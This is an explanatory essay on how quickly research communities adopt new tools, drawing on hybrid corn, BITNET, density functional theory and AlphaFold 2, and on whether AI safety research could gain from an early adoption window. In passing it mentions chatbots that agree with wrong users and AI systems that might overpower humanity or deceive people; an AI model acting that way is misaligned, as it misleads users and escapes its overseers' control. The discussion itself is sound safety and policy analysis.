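# How quickly research communities adopt new AI tools, and whether safety research can gain from adopting them first

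## What adoption is, and why the order of discoveries matters

A research tool is any instrument, program or method that researchers use to get results, such as a microscope, a statistics package or a program that predicts the shape of a protein. Many of the newest tools are AI systems, including coding agents, which write, run and correct code by themselves over many steps. It can take months or decades for most of the people who could use a new tool to adopt it. Economists have long studied this delay, and it has recently become a practical matter for people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Some of them hope that safety researchers could start using each new AI system before researchers who are trying to make AI more capable do, and so have protections ready by the time anyone needs them.

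### Adoption and adoption lag

Adoption means using a tool as a regular part of research. A biologist who files three papers in a reference manager and then goes back to a folder of PDFs has tried the program but not adopted it. Economists make a similar distinction for whole countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization, separates the share of potential users who have taken up a technology at all from how heavily those users rely on it. Across 31 technologies, it estimates that developing economies use what they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

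The adoption lag is the time from when a tool becomes usable for a task to when a given research community routinely uses it for that task. If a spreadsheet program could handle a laboratory's stock list from 2020, but the staff kept the list on paper until 2023, the lag was three years. The lag starts when the tool can do the task, which may be well after someone invents or announces it. Because the lag is measured for each task, the same AI model can have a short lag for writing code and a long one for planning experiments.

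The best-known long-run figures measure from an earlier point, the technology's invention, to its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found that this took an average of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries, and that newer technologies arrived faster. Fink and colleagues put the lag at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. Part of that drop may be due to the cutoff date, since a technology invented after 2000 has not existed long enough to have a fifty-year lag. These lags also don't apply to a laboratory that can open an account with a new AI model on the day of its release.

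### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research is meant to make AI systems reliable, understandable and safe, or to protect society from their misuse. For example, safety researchers might check whether a chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, and work out how to stop it. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Capabilities researchers might get the same chatbot to solve harder algebra problems or fit on a phone.

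Both definitions depend on what researchers intend, but their work can have a different effect. *Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of AI safety tests, describes a tight connection between many safety properties and general ability. A developer can therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress. It is hard to guess which tests move independently of ability, so someone has to measure this. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety researchers who want to show that their work shifts the balance should make improvements that are roughly independent of general capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, a system's ability to notice unusual inputs. It tends to improve as ordinary models become more accurate, but researchers can also improve it without simply raising accuracy.

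Any such measurement would miss some effects. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a study of how to read and steer what goes on inside a language model, includes a questionnaire on its own likely consequences. According to the answers, the work mainly improves transparency and control, but it could do harm by making people worry less about deceptive AI, which might lead companies or countries to race harder to build AI.

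### Differential progress

Differential progress means advancing protective knowledge faster than the risky knowledge it must keep up with. In its modern form, the idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He began by arguing that bans are unreliable. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfectly enforced ban is sometimes good enough. For example, closing most of the factories that make ozone-destroying chemicals still helps if a few keep operating. But a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be catastrophic.

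Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. The policy that follows, differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom also argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should come before nanotechnology, although both are dangerous. His reason was that superintelligence could help build defences against hostile nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

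Michael Nielsen (2024) notes that the concept is older than that paper, which introduced the term. In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg thinks the earliest case of speeding up one technology to counter another may be the work of Mo Zi's followers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours while teaching the likely victims how to withstand a siege.

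In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned Bostrom's suggestion into a more general rule, that governments and funders should look for technologies that reduce the risks of other technologies and change their relative timing. They sort technologies by their effect on risk. A risk-increasing technology causes harm or could cause a catastrophe. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture modifies a coal-fired power station. A defensive technology protects people from the risky one without changing it, as new encryption that a quantum computer cannot break would do. A substitute gives a similar benefit at less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. AI safety research includes both safety and defensive technologies. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack is an example of the first, and repairing a hospital's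 software so that the attack fails is an example of the second.

Anyone applying the rule must foresee which technologies are harmful and be able to shift their timing. Such foresight has a mixed record. Sandberg recounts that in the 1960s, officials told the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that research on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value. The censors allowed the work to be published openly, and American engineers translated it and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Shifting the timing looks more feasible, at least for technologies that get cheaper with practice. The price of solar modules has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, so early buyers helped solar power become competitive sooner. Sandbrink and colleagues later made more modest claims for their approach. Their October 2022 abstract proposed a "principle" of responsible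 innovation, while the December 2023 revision offers one lens among others, not a substitute for broader governance.

### Why order matters if everything gets discovered

Bostrom has also proposed the technology completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Taken at face value, this seems to make the order of discovery unimportant, since every order leads to the same knowledge in the end.

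Different orders of discovery can lead to the same inventions but cause different amounts of harm along the way. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European ships to the Americas. If space rocketry had preceded nuclear weapons, people might have been living off the planet by the time a nuclear war could threaten everyone on it. The order matters in these cases because deaths can't be undone, and it matters much less where harm is slight or reversible.

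If a risky technology comes into use at date R and its protection arrives at a later date P, the world goes unprotected for P − R years. Suppose, for illustration, that each unprotected year carries a 10% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through three such years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Bringing the protection forward by two years raises it to 90%. In this simple model, bringing the protection forward gains nothing if it was going to arrive before the technology anyway.

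P has to be the date when a protection comes into use, so it depends on adoption as well as invention. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised firing. Orders required the locks, but the military resented them and installation lagged for years. According to one account that Sandberg cites, someone may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

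There are two ways to close the gap, and delaying R is the more obvious. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of how fast a society should scale up an uncertain technology. In the model, harms can become harder to fix as the technology spreads, which makes time at small scale especially valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence. It argues that racing shortens the time developers spend at each level of capability, so less safety research gets done before the next level arrives.

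Delay, however, usually needs broad agreement, because one defector can develop what everyone else has given up. Bringing P forward takes only one funder who judges a protective project correctly, even if most others wrongly turn it down.

### The early-window claim

In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied this reasoning to uses of AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. They argue that general progress in AI will drive the development of many applications, but that people still have some choice over when a particular one appears. The applications they want sooner include forecasting tools, systems that help rival parties negotiate, and the automation of AI safety research. They say the right preparation, such as of data, software and computing budgets, could make these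 applications ready "as soon as underlying AI progress supports them".

The claim assumes a gap between what a model can do and what anyone has made it useful for. In a recorded conversation about the piece, Vaintrob estimated that this gap lasts at least months. This was an impression, based partly on how few companies were then building AI applications compared with the opportunities. It needs to be checked in each field against the later evidence on adoption lags.

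Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that a few months can matter because, when AI is improving quickly, a small difference in time can mean a large difference in capability, and a small acceleration can change which of two abilities arrives first. Suppose that AI systems will be able to break into hospital networks in June, and that tools for finding and repairing the weaknesses would otherwise be ready in August. Speeding up work on the repair tools by three months would make them ready in May, before the attacks become possible. They add in a footnote that the protective ability must arrive early enough for people to build the systems that depend on it. If hospitals need until winter to install the repairs, having the tools in May does little good.

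They concede that the opportunity may be limited. It is hard to imagine moving an important application forward by decades, because businesses will develop valuable uses soon after they become possible. In some cases the room for acceleration "might be only a few months or weeks", especially for fashionable applications with obvious commercial value. Less profitable ones might leave room for many months or even years. Safety researchers want coding agents as much as anyone, but these are among the most commercially valuable AI applications, so there is probably little room to accelerate them. If there is more room anywhere, it is more likely to be in specialised safety tools that few customers would pay for.

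Gains may also be temporary. In the *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt grant that the market might have done the same work anyway, or that the next general model might make that work trivial to repeat. They reply that a temporary lead can still be worth having if it falls at a critical moment or helps to produce the next improvement. That seems right, but the case then depends on timing that nobody can predict well.

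Another difficulty arises when the protective work is research on AI itself. Vaccines and biological weapons are separate products, so a government can fund one without the other. But an AI system that designs and runs machine-learning experiments is equally useful to a team studying why models deceive people and to a team training a stronger model. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026), William MacAskill identifies the ability to do AI research and development as the most worrying capability, and proposes restricting it while encouraging AI for forecasting, policy advice and reaching agreements. This restriction would probably also deprive safety researchers of much of the automation they hope for.

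With a shared ability like this, people can still change the order of use, meaning who applies it first and to what. The early window is the period when one research community uses a new AI ability and another does not yet, and the head start is the length of that period in months.

The window may also be narrow because AI systems could become dangerous soon after they become useful for safety research. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on using AI labour for AI safety, describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up capabilities research, which produces better AI systems. In the other, they strengthen safety, which lets people use more capable systems without losing control of them. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. The best time to try is a "sweet spot" in which the systems can help enormously but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. Carlsmith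 is not sure that it exists. Systems might become useful and dangerous at the same point, or progress might be too fast for people to benefit from the sweet spot.

AI developers think the first loop may soon speed up. In a 2026 statement that Jack Clark reproduced, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it.

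Whether safety researchers can use an early window depends on four things. The first is how long adoption lags are in practice. If capabilities researchers take up a new model within days, there is hardly a window. The second is how much a head start is worth, since a few months with a tool that barely speeds up the work would change little. The third is who can start first. The companies that build the strongest models can use them before anyone outside, and they also do capabilities research. The fourth is how much preparation helps. Datasets and software built in advance might shorten the lag by months, or the next model might make them unnecessary.

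## The steps from a tool's release to its routine use

A laboratory usually goes through several steps between hearing about a new AI tool and relying on it. Suppose a chemistry group could use a new AI model to plan how to make its molecules. Someone has to get an account, and someone has to realise that the model could do this. The group then has to learn how to prompt the model, connect it to the group's records of past reactions, and find out how often its plans work. When the group publishes, referees have to accept a method that came from a model, and a student who relied on it has to convince employers that the work took some skill.

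The adoption lag has six steps: access, awareness, learning, fitting the tool into existing work, trusting its output, and acceptance by reviewers and employers. Some steps can overlap. For example, a student can read the manual while the university negotiates the licence. Money shortens some steps much more than others.

Groups go through these steps at different speeds, and the classic study of how their delays add up across a community is about corn.

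### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

In the 1930s American seed producers began to sell large amounts of hybrid corn, which they bred by crossing specially inbred plants. It yielded perhaps 15 to 20% more per acre than ordinary corn. Iowa's farmers planted it on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940, while Georgia's did not get properly started until about 1948. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral dissertation in economics, set out to explain such differences. He took the share of corn acreage under hybrids, year by year, in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted an S-shaped curve called the logistic to each:

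P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the percentage of acreage planted with hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling that P approaches, and b is the slope, which sets how fast P approaches it. The constant a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting point, and Griliches defined the start as the date when P passed 10% of its ceiling.

The S shape comes from the curve's rate of growth, which is b × P × (1 − P/K). Growth is slow at first because few farmers use the seed, fastest when acreage is at half the ceiling, and slow again as acreage nears the ceiling. Acreage goes from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years with a slope of 1 and in eight years with a slope of 0.5.

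To fit the curves, Griliches tried different ceilings on special graph paper until the points for a state lay close to a straight line. He then estimated a and b by ordinary regression, leaving out years when adoption was below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling. The fits were very close, with r² between 0.89 and 0.99 for the states, but he advised treating these figures with caution because the method gives little weight to errors in the middle of the curve. The last column of this table follows from the slopes he estimated.

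| State | Start | Slope | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 90% | 7.4 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| North Carolina | 1945 | 0.35 | 80% | 12.6 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

Georgia started almost three years after North Carolina, but on these curves it reached 90% of its ceiling about a year sooner. Late starts and slow climbs had different causes.

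When farmers began planting hybrid corn depended on the seed producers. A hybrid that did well in Iowa could fail in Georgia, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Companies went first to the places where farmers grew the most corn, and southern farmers started late because nobody offered them good hybrids until the mid-1940s. A general AI model may be similar, since it is often of little use to a laboratory until someone has prepared the data and software for that laboratory's problems.

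The slope depended mostly on what farmers stood to gain. Hybrids raised harvests by a roughly constant percentage, so they added more bushels where harvests were already good. A 20% increase adds 10 bushels to a harvest of 50, but only 4 to a harvest of 20. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more in total. Measures of the gain per acre and the corn acreage per farm accounted for between 57% and 69% of the variation in slopes, depending on the equation. Griliches's explanation was that people respond faster to a bigger reward and, in an uncertain world, notice a bigger difference sooner. The same should be true of research tools. Users can tell the same day if a program cuts a week of analysis to an hour, but they might need over a thousand trials to be sure that it raises the success rate of an experiment from 50% to 55%.

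Profit may not fully explain adoption, even for corn. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, conceded that poor corn land and poor people went together so closely that he could hardly separate their effects. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936, when Iowa's farmers were already switching. Hybrids won almost all of the Iowa field trials, but farmers had to buy new seed each year instead of saving their own. Sutch attributes the early switching to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Then the droughts of 1934 and 1936 showed that one experimental hybrid could survive where ordinary corn withered.

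This is a serious objection to Griliches's account of the first few years in Iowa. It weakens his comparison between regions less, because most of them reached their start after 1936. Sutch also points out that the seed kept improving, so a farmer who waited got a better product. People who put off learning this year's AI model because they expect next year's to be easier to use are making a similar choice.

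The logistic curve also describes past adoption much better than it predicts future adoption. While P is far below K, the formula is almost the same as exponential growth, and many combinations of a and K fit the data equally well. Griliches could estimate his ceilings because most of the farmers he studied had finished switching, but nobody can estimate the ceiling from the curve for an AI tool that 2% of a field uses.

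### Access and awareness

Universities went through a comparable change when they joined computer networks. BITNET, which opened in 1981, let academics exchange email and files. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) traced when 430 American institutions joined BITNET and when they acquired an internet domain name. Both spread along S-curves. Nearly all of the 25 top-ranked institutions had BITNET within about five years and domain names within about two. Outside the top 50, only half had BITNET by 1990.

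Money can shorten the access step by paying for subscriptions, computers and people to run them. It helps little when a developer limits a model to a few selected users, or when a hospital's lawyers must first decide whether patient records may leave the hospital.

Once a tool is on sale, access may not be the main obstacle. In *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023) matched 23,918 scientists outside computer science who had published a first AI paper between 2012 and 2020 with similar scientists who had published none. They identified AI papers by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a database of more than 230 million articles, for 47 AI terms. Both scientists in each pair had started publishing in the same year and field, and both published in the same field in the year of the AI paper. This matching removes much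 of the effect of age and of AI being more useful in some fields than in others.

After adjusting for other factors, the study found that having a supercomputer at one's institution made no clear difference overall, although it seemed to matter in chemistry and medicine. This measure was rough, because it relied on an AI search engine to identify which universities had one. Colleagues mattered much more. The AI users had previously written papers with an average of 15 people who had AI experience, compared with 9 for the non-users. Scientists at the 10% of institutions most specialised in AI had about 80% higher odds of being the one in their pair who adopted it. Scientists were also more likely to use AI if they had worked with computer scientists or people new to publishing, and less likely if they had many collaborators from their own field.

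Bianchini and colleagues think that such contacts give researchers "about-knowledge", a rough idea of what another field can do without the ability to do it themselves. A biologist who has lunch with a machine-learning researcher may learn that a program can count cells in photographs, and that is enough for her to try it. The results fit this explanation but can't prove it, because a biologist who already liked working with large datasets would probably seek out both computer scientists and AI.

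In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named a broader version of this idea "absorptive capacity", meaning an organisation's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This ability depends largely on what the organisation's members already know. A funder can pay for seminars or put a machine-learning specialist in every biology department, which should make researchers aware of new tools sooner. But the background knowledge that makes a new result look useful takes years to build, so the spending has to begin before the tool exists. Absorptive capacity is also a reason to expect short lags in capabilities research, because people who train AI models already know a great deal about what a new one might do.

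### Learning and reorganisation

Researchers next have to learn to use the tool. In a 2023 *Nature* survey of more than 1,600 researchers, cited by Bianchini and colleagues, the most common obstacles named by those who had already tried AI were a lack of skills (80%) and a lack of training (70%). Only 35% named a lack of computing power. Researchers who had never used AI mostly said it wasn't useful for their work, but they may have been right or simply unaware of how it could help.

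Many scientists stop after one attempt. Only about 54% of the first-time users in the OpenAlex sample published another AI paper. That share would probably be higher if the data covered more years, since someone who began in 2019 had only until 2020 to publish a second. Even then, a first paper would be a poor sign of regular use.

Bianchini and colleagues matched 13,211 scientists who used AI again after their first time with first-time users who did not. Scientists who had previously collaborated with computer scientists were more likely to continue. But those with more computer scientists as co-authors on their first AI paper were slightly less likely to continue, probably because the specialists did the AI work and took the skill with them when the project ended. A grant for hiring an expert may therefore produce a result quickly without making the laboratory better able to produce the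 next one. Grants can also pay for courses, simpler software and time away from other duties, but the researchers still have to practise.

Some people also have more to gain from learning a tool than others. Ding and colleagues followed the publications of 3,771 life scientists over 25 years and found no significant average increase in papers after BITNET arrived, but the effect differed widely between groups. Scientists 9 to 14 years past their doctorates published about 16% more, while those in the latest career stage published no more. Women published about 13% more. Scientists at institutions ranked 26th to 50th published 17% more, while those at the top 25 published no more papers, although their papers appeared in more influential journals.

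The average result was not robust. The journal version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Winkler, Levin and colleagues, 2010), used a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists and did find a positive average effect of BITNET. In both versions, women and scientists outside the elite institutions gained more. So output did not rise most at the universities that connected first, and a community that gets a tool early might have less use for it than one that gets it later.

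People who have learned a new tool may still use it in a routine designed for the old one. The best-known example is Paul David's 1990 account of electric motors. In steam-powered factories, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave every machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. This happened on a large scale in the United States in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened.

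When firms train staff, write software and redesign their procedures around a new technology, economic statistics include the cost but leave out most of what the firms are building. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, when the investment increases output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Similarly, a laboratory that spends the spring rebuilding its data system around a coding agent would publish less that year, and an observer might conclude that the agent was useless.

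BITNET provides some evidence of a delay in research itself. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, studied 270 American universities through 16,495 papers in seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. For every pair of universities, they compared how often researchers wrote papers together before and after both had joined BITNET, using pairs not yet connected as a control. A connection raised the rate of collaboration by about 40%, and by 133% between a top-tier and a middle-tier university. Collaboration did not change when only one of the two had joined, as one would expect of a network.

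Collaboration did not increase in the years before a pair connected. It began to rise the year after, and rose substantially two and three years after. Part of this delay is the time it takes to do and publish a study, so adjusting to the network must have taken less than three years. Collaboration also did not dip at the start, so this is evidence of late gains but not of a full J-curve. Because the seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers, Agrawal and Goldfarb could not tell whether research as a whole sped up or different people did the same amount of it.

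Money helps with reorganisation when it pays for engineers or for a second system that runs alongside the old one. But a laboratory in the middle of a five-year study can't change its measurements without spoiling the comparison. People who are good at the old routine may also resist a new one in which their skill counts for less.

### Trust and acceptance

Iowa's farmers sensibly tested hybrid seed before trusting it. Griliches noted that almost none of them planted all of their corn with it the first time. They tried a small plot, compared the harvests and planted more the next year. Even a rich farmer could make this comparison only once a year, because there was only one harvest.

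Researchers can test some tools much faster than others. If an AI model solves equations, a group can give it a thousand problems with known answers in an afternoon, and buying more computers makes the test even faster. If a model predicts which compounds will still be safe after a year of use, a real test takes a year. Shared sets of test problems shorten testing because each laboratory no longer has to build its own. They help less with rare errors, which may appear only after many people have used the tool for a long time.

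Trust within the laboratory isn't enough if a referee rejects the paper. There is little direct evidence about this step, but some findings by Bianchini and colleagues are relevant. First-time users whose AI paper attracted more citations were more likely to write another, perhaps because the good reception encouraged them. Highly cited scientists were less likely than comparable colleagues to try AI. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that successful scientists have more to lose by departing from the methods that made them successful. Their existing methods may also simply work well.

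Journals can shorten this step by stating which uses of AI they allow and what authors must disclose, and funders can pay for replications that referees can use as evidence. But universities usually review their staff on a fixed schedule, and a field can take years to agree on what counts as good evidence. A team inside an AI company can use its own results without publishing them in a journal, but it still has to convince the colleagues who would act on them.

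### Three ways to measure adoption

Estimates of how far AI has spread in science differ enormously, partly because researchers count different things. The most common method is to count papers that mention or cite an AI tool. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this method on about half a million papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. They sorted the citations by whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it as background. Over the previous five years, counting every citing paper overstated adoption by 160%, giving 260 papers for every 100 that had used a model.

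Counts of papers can also be too low. They miss a chemist who has a chatbot write the code for a graph and never says so. Trišović and colleagues would also miss a paper that cites a model once in its introduction and later uses it without citing it again. The counts also lag behind use, because research and publication take time. In the engineering journals that Agrawal and Goldfarb studied, about six months typically passed between submission and publication. The models that scientists use are typically three to six years old when the paper appears, but their age isn't a pure measure of adoption lag either, because someone may choose an old model that does the job.

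Surveys capture uses that papers leave out, but they tend to overstate adoption. A person who tried a chatbot once can truthfully answer yes, and people who care about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Some users may hide their use, which would lower the figure. As Trišović and colleagues point out, a survey also doesn't show how central the tool was to the work. Surveys are a poor way to date adoption, since few people remember when they began to use something. Ding and colleagues avoided that problem by using the dates on which institutions connected, but they had to assume that scientists used the connection once they had access.

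Usage logs are a provider's records of who used its service and when. They date each use to the second and show whether a person came back. They overstate adoption if an analyst counts every account that was ever active, or treats the thousands of requests that one coding agent sends overnight as the work of many people. They understate it when researchers download a model and run it on their own machines, so the provider has no record of that use. This omission is large in science because, by Trišović and colleagues' count, 78% of the models that scientists adopted since 2019 can be downloaded by anyone.

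If safety researchers' early lead in using a tool lasts only a few months, published papers would reveal it only after it had ended. A monthly survey might detect it, if it measured regular use for a particular task. Usage logs could show the lead as it happened, but they belong to the AI companies, which would first have to work out which of their users are doing safety research.

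## Computational chemistry and protein structure prediction

Chemists took about thirty years to begin using density functional theory in large numbers. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, made the AI system AlphaFold 2 a regular part of some of their experiments in less than three. When AlphaFold 2 arrived, their field already had a lot of prepared infrastructure, meaning datasets, tests, software and working practices. Comparing the two histories gives some idea of how much that preparation speeds adoption, although accuracy and the price of computing also differed.

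### Density functional theory

In principle, a chemist can calculate how a molecule behaves by solving the Schrödinger equation for its electrons. The trouble is the size of the calculation. The equation needs three coordinates for every electron, so benzene, with 42 electrons, needs 126. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density, meaning how thickly the electrons are spread at each point in space, is enough to determine a molecule's lowest energy. The density has only three coordinates, however large the molecule. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Sham turned this into a practical method by splitting the energy into four parts:

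E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + Exc[n]

Here n is the electron density, T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and J is the energy of the ordinary electrical repulsion between them. A computer can calculate T, V and J. Exc covers everything else, and nobody knows a usable exact formula for it, so chemists choose an approximation, called a functional. The simplest functionals use only the density at each point.

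Haunschild, Barth and French (2019), in *A comprehensive analysis of the history of DFT*, searched a database of chemical literature for papers that its indexers had tagged with the theory's name. They found 114,138 published by the end of 2014. Only 13 date from before 1980, though the tags probably miss some early work, because indexers may have been slow to start using the term. Yearly output began to climb steeply in 1995, which is a reasonable date for the take-off, and later doubled every five or six years, about twice as fast as the chemical literature as a whole. At that rate, chemists must have been publishing over 10,000 of these papers a year by the early 2010s.

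Packaging was not the main obstacle in the 1970s, at least for quantum chemistry in general. John Pople's group had written Gaussian 70, a program for an older method called Hartree–Fock, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. Chemists could order it from the Quantum Chemistry Program Exchange, a software library at Indiana University that mailed programs on punched cards and magnetic tape for a handling fee. *GAUSSIAN 70*, the catalogue entry by Hehre, Lathan and colleagues, lists detailed instructions and three worked examples. It also shows how limited the computers of the time were. The program could handle at most 35 atoms, and even for molecules with up to 10 or 12 atoms besides hydrogen, its least demanding calculations needed about 20 times as much computation as simpler methods that took some of their numbers from experiments.

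Theorists and experimenters also had little to do with each other. The organic chemist Paul von Ragué Schleyer, who adopted Pople's programs early, recalls in *An appreciation* (Schleyer, 2001) "three decades of struggle" before computational chemistry won general acceptance. Theorists dismissed him as a "black box user" who didn't understand quantum chemistry, and most of his fellow organic chemists thought computed results didn't deserve serious attention. In the 1970s he sometimes spoke at a theorists' conference one week and an organic chemists' conference the next, and his talks appealed to neither audience. Because his side won, Schleyer may remember the opposition as fiercer than it was, but other chemists could hardly adopt a method whose results their colleagues refused to discuss.

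Computing power became less of a problem in the following years. *John Anthony Pople* (Gordon, Kim and Ratner, 2005) attributes the move from central computers to workstations partly to Pople's group, which received the third VAX minicomputer ever made. Companies also began to combine several methods in one package and sell it to chemists who did not write programs. *Only the Initiates Will Have the Secrets Revealed* (Hocquet and Wieber, 2017), a history of the field's quarrels over software, reports that the number of papers using commercial chemistry software grew exponentially in the 1980s.

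By the late 1980s many chemists had computers, software packages and receptive colleagues, but they still rarely used density functional theory, mainly because it was not accurate enough. In 1988 Axel Becke, and separately Chengteh Lee, Weitao Yang and Robert Parr, published functionals that use both the electron density at each point and how steeply it changes there. These were more accurate and took hardly any more computing. Becke's work in 1993 led to hybrid functionals, which mix in part of the Hartree–Fock result. They were more accurate still, but considerably slower.

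Gaussian added density functional methods in a 1993 release, Gaussian 92/DFT. People who already used the program for Hartree–Fock calculations could try the new functionals by changing a word or two in their input. Use of density functional methods took off about two years later. The papers that Haunschild and colleagues collected cite some version of Gaussian 43,736 times, more often than they cite any scientific article.

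Licences caused trouble mainly after the take-off, when many chemists depended on the same program. In December 2001 Jen-Shiang Kenny Yu, a doctoral student in Taiwan, announced on a mailing list that he had measured how fast Gaussian ran on various personal computers. Other chemists asked for the file he had used to build it. The company behind Gaussian told him that sharing his modified version would break the licence, and 33 people joined the argument. The company's head, Mike Frisch, replied that untested versions would give unreliable results and burden its support staff. Phil Hultin, an experimental chemist, compared the company to a high priest who reveals his secrets only to initiates, "and then only after years of study". Hocquet and Wieber point out that readable source code is little help to an experimenter who needs a clear manual. Papers using the theory kept increasing throughout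 these years, so the licence seems to have annoyed chemists more than it held them back.

For most of the thirty-year delay, density functional theory wasn't yet accurate enough for the molecules chemists cared about, so that part of the delay was not adoption lag. The lag before the take-off was about seven years if the theory became usable in 1988, or about two if it became usable only with the hybrid functionals of 1993.

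### What was ready for AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

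AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of other people's work. Since the early 1970s, biologists have deposited the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and since the 1990s they have had to do so before publishing. US government agencies paid for much of the archive's upkeep (Chakraborty et al., 2026). AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 of these structures. It also compares a protein's amino acid chain with related chains from other species. When two amino acids tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein.

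The field also had an independent test, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked teams to predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. One of the main scores, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their true positions. The assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the winning teams' average scores rarely rose above 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

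DeepMind had AlphaFold2 to itself for about eight months, until it released the code on 15 July 2021. Chemistry World reported that David Baker's group at the University of Washington built its own program, RoseTTAFold, during that time, partly from five hints it had picked up from DeepMind. The group released its code on the same day.

Most biologists never had to run the code, because that same month DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put about 365,000 predicted structures in a free database, covering almost all human proteins. A year later the database held more than 200 million. The two organizations left out viral proteins for safety reasons and very long proteins because predicting their structures needed too much computing.

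### How quickly biologists adopted it

The AlphaFold database had 1.34 million unique visitors by about the start of 2023, and FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on* puts the number of users at over 3 million in November 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reports more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that have "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology". The second figure must use a very broad definition, since it is almost six times the first. None of these figures distinguishes regular users from people who looked up only one protein.

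Deposits in the Protein Data Bank are better evidence, because each comes from a finished experiment. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) linked deposits to the papers that describe them and found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 were from papers that cite AlphaFold 2. The share had followed an S-shaped curve, like the one for hybrid corn, and was already levelling off. A logistic curve fitted to the first 18 months would have predicted this, although Sun and colleagues checked only in hindsight.

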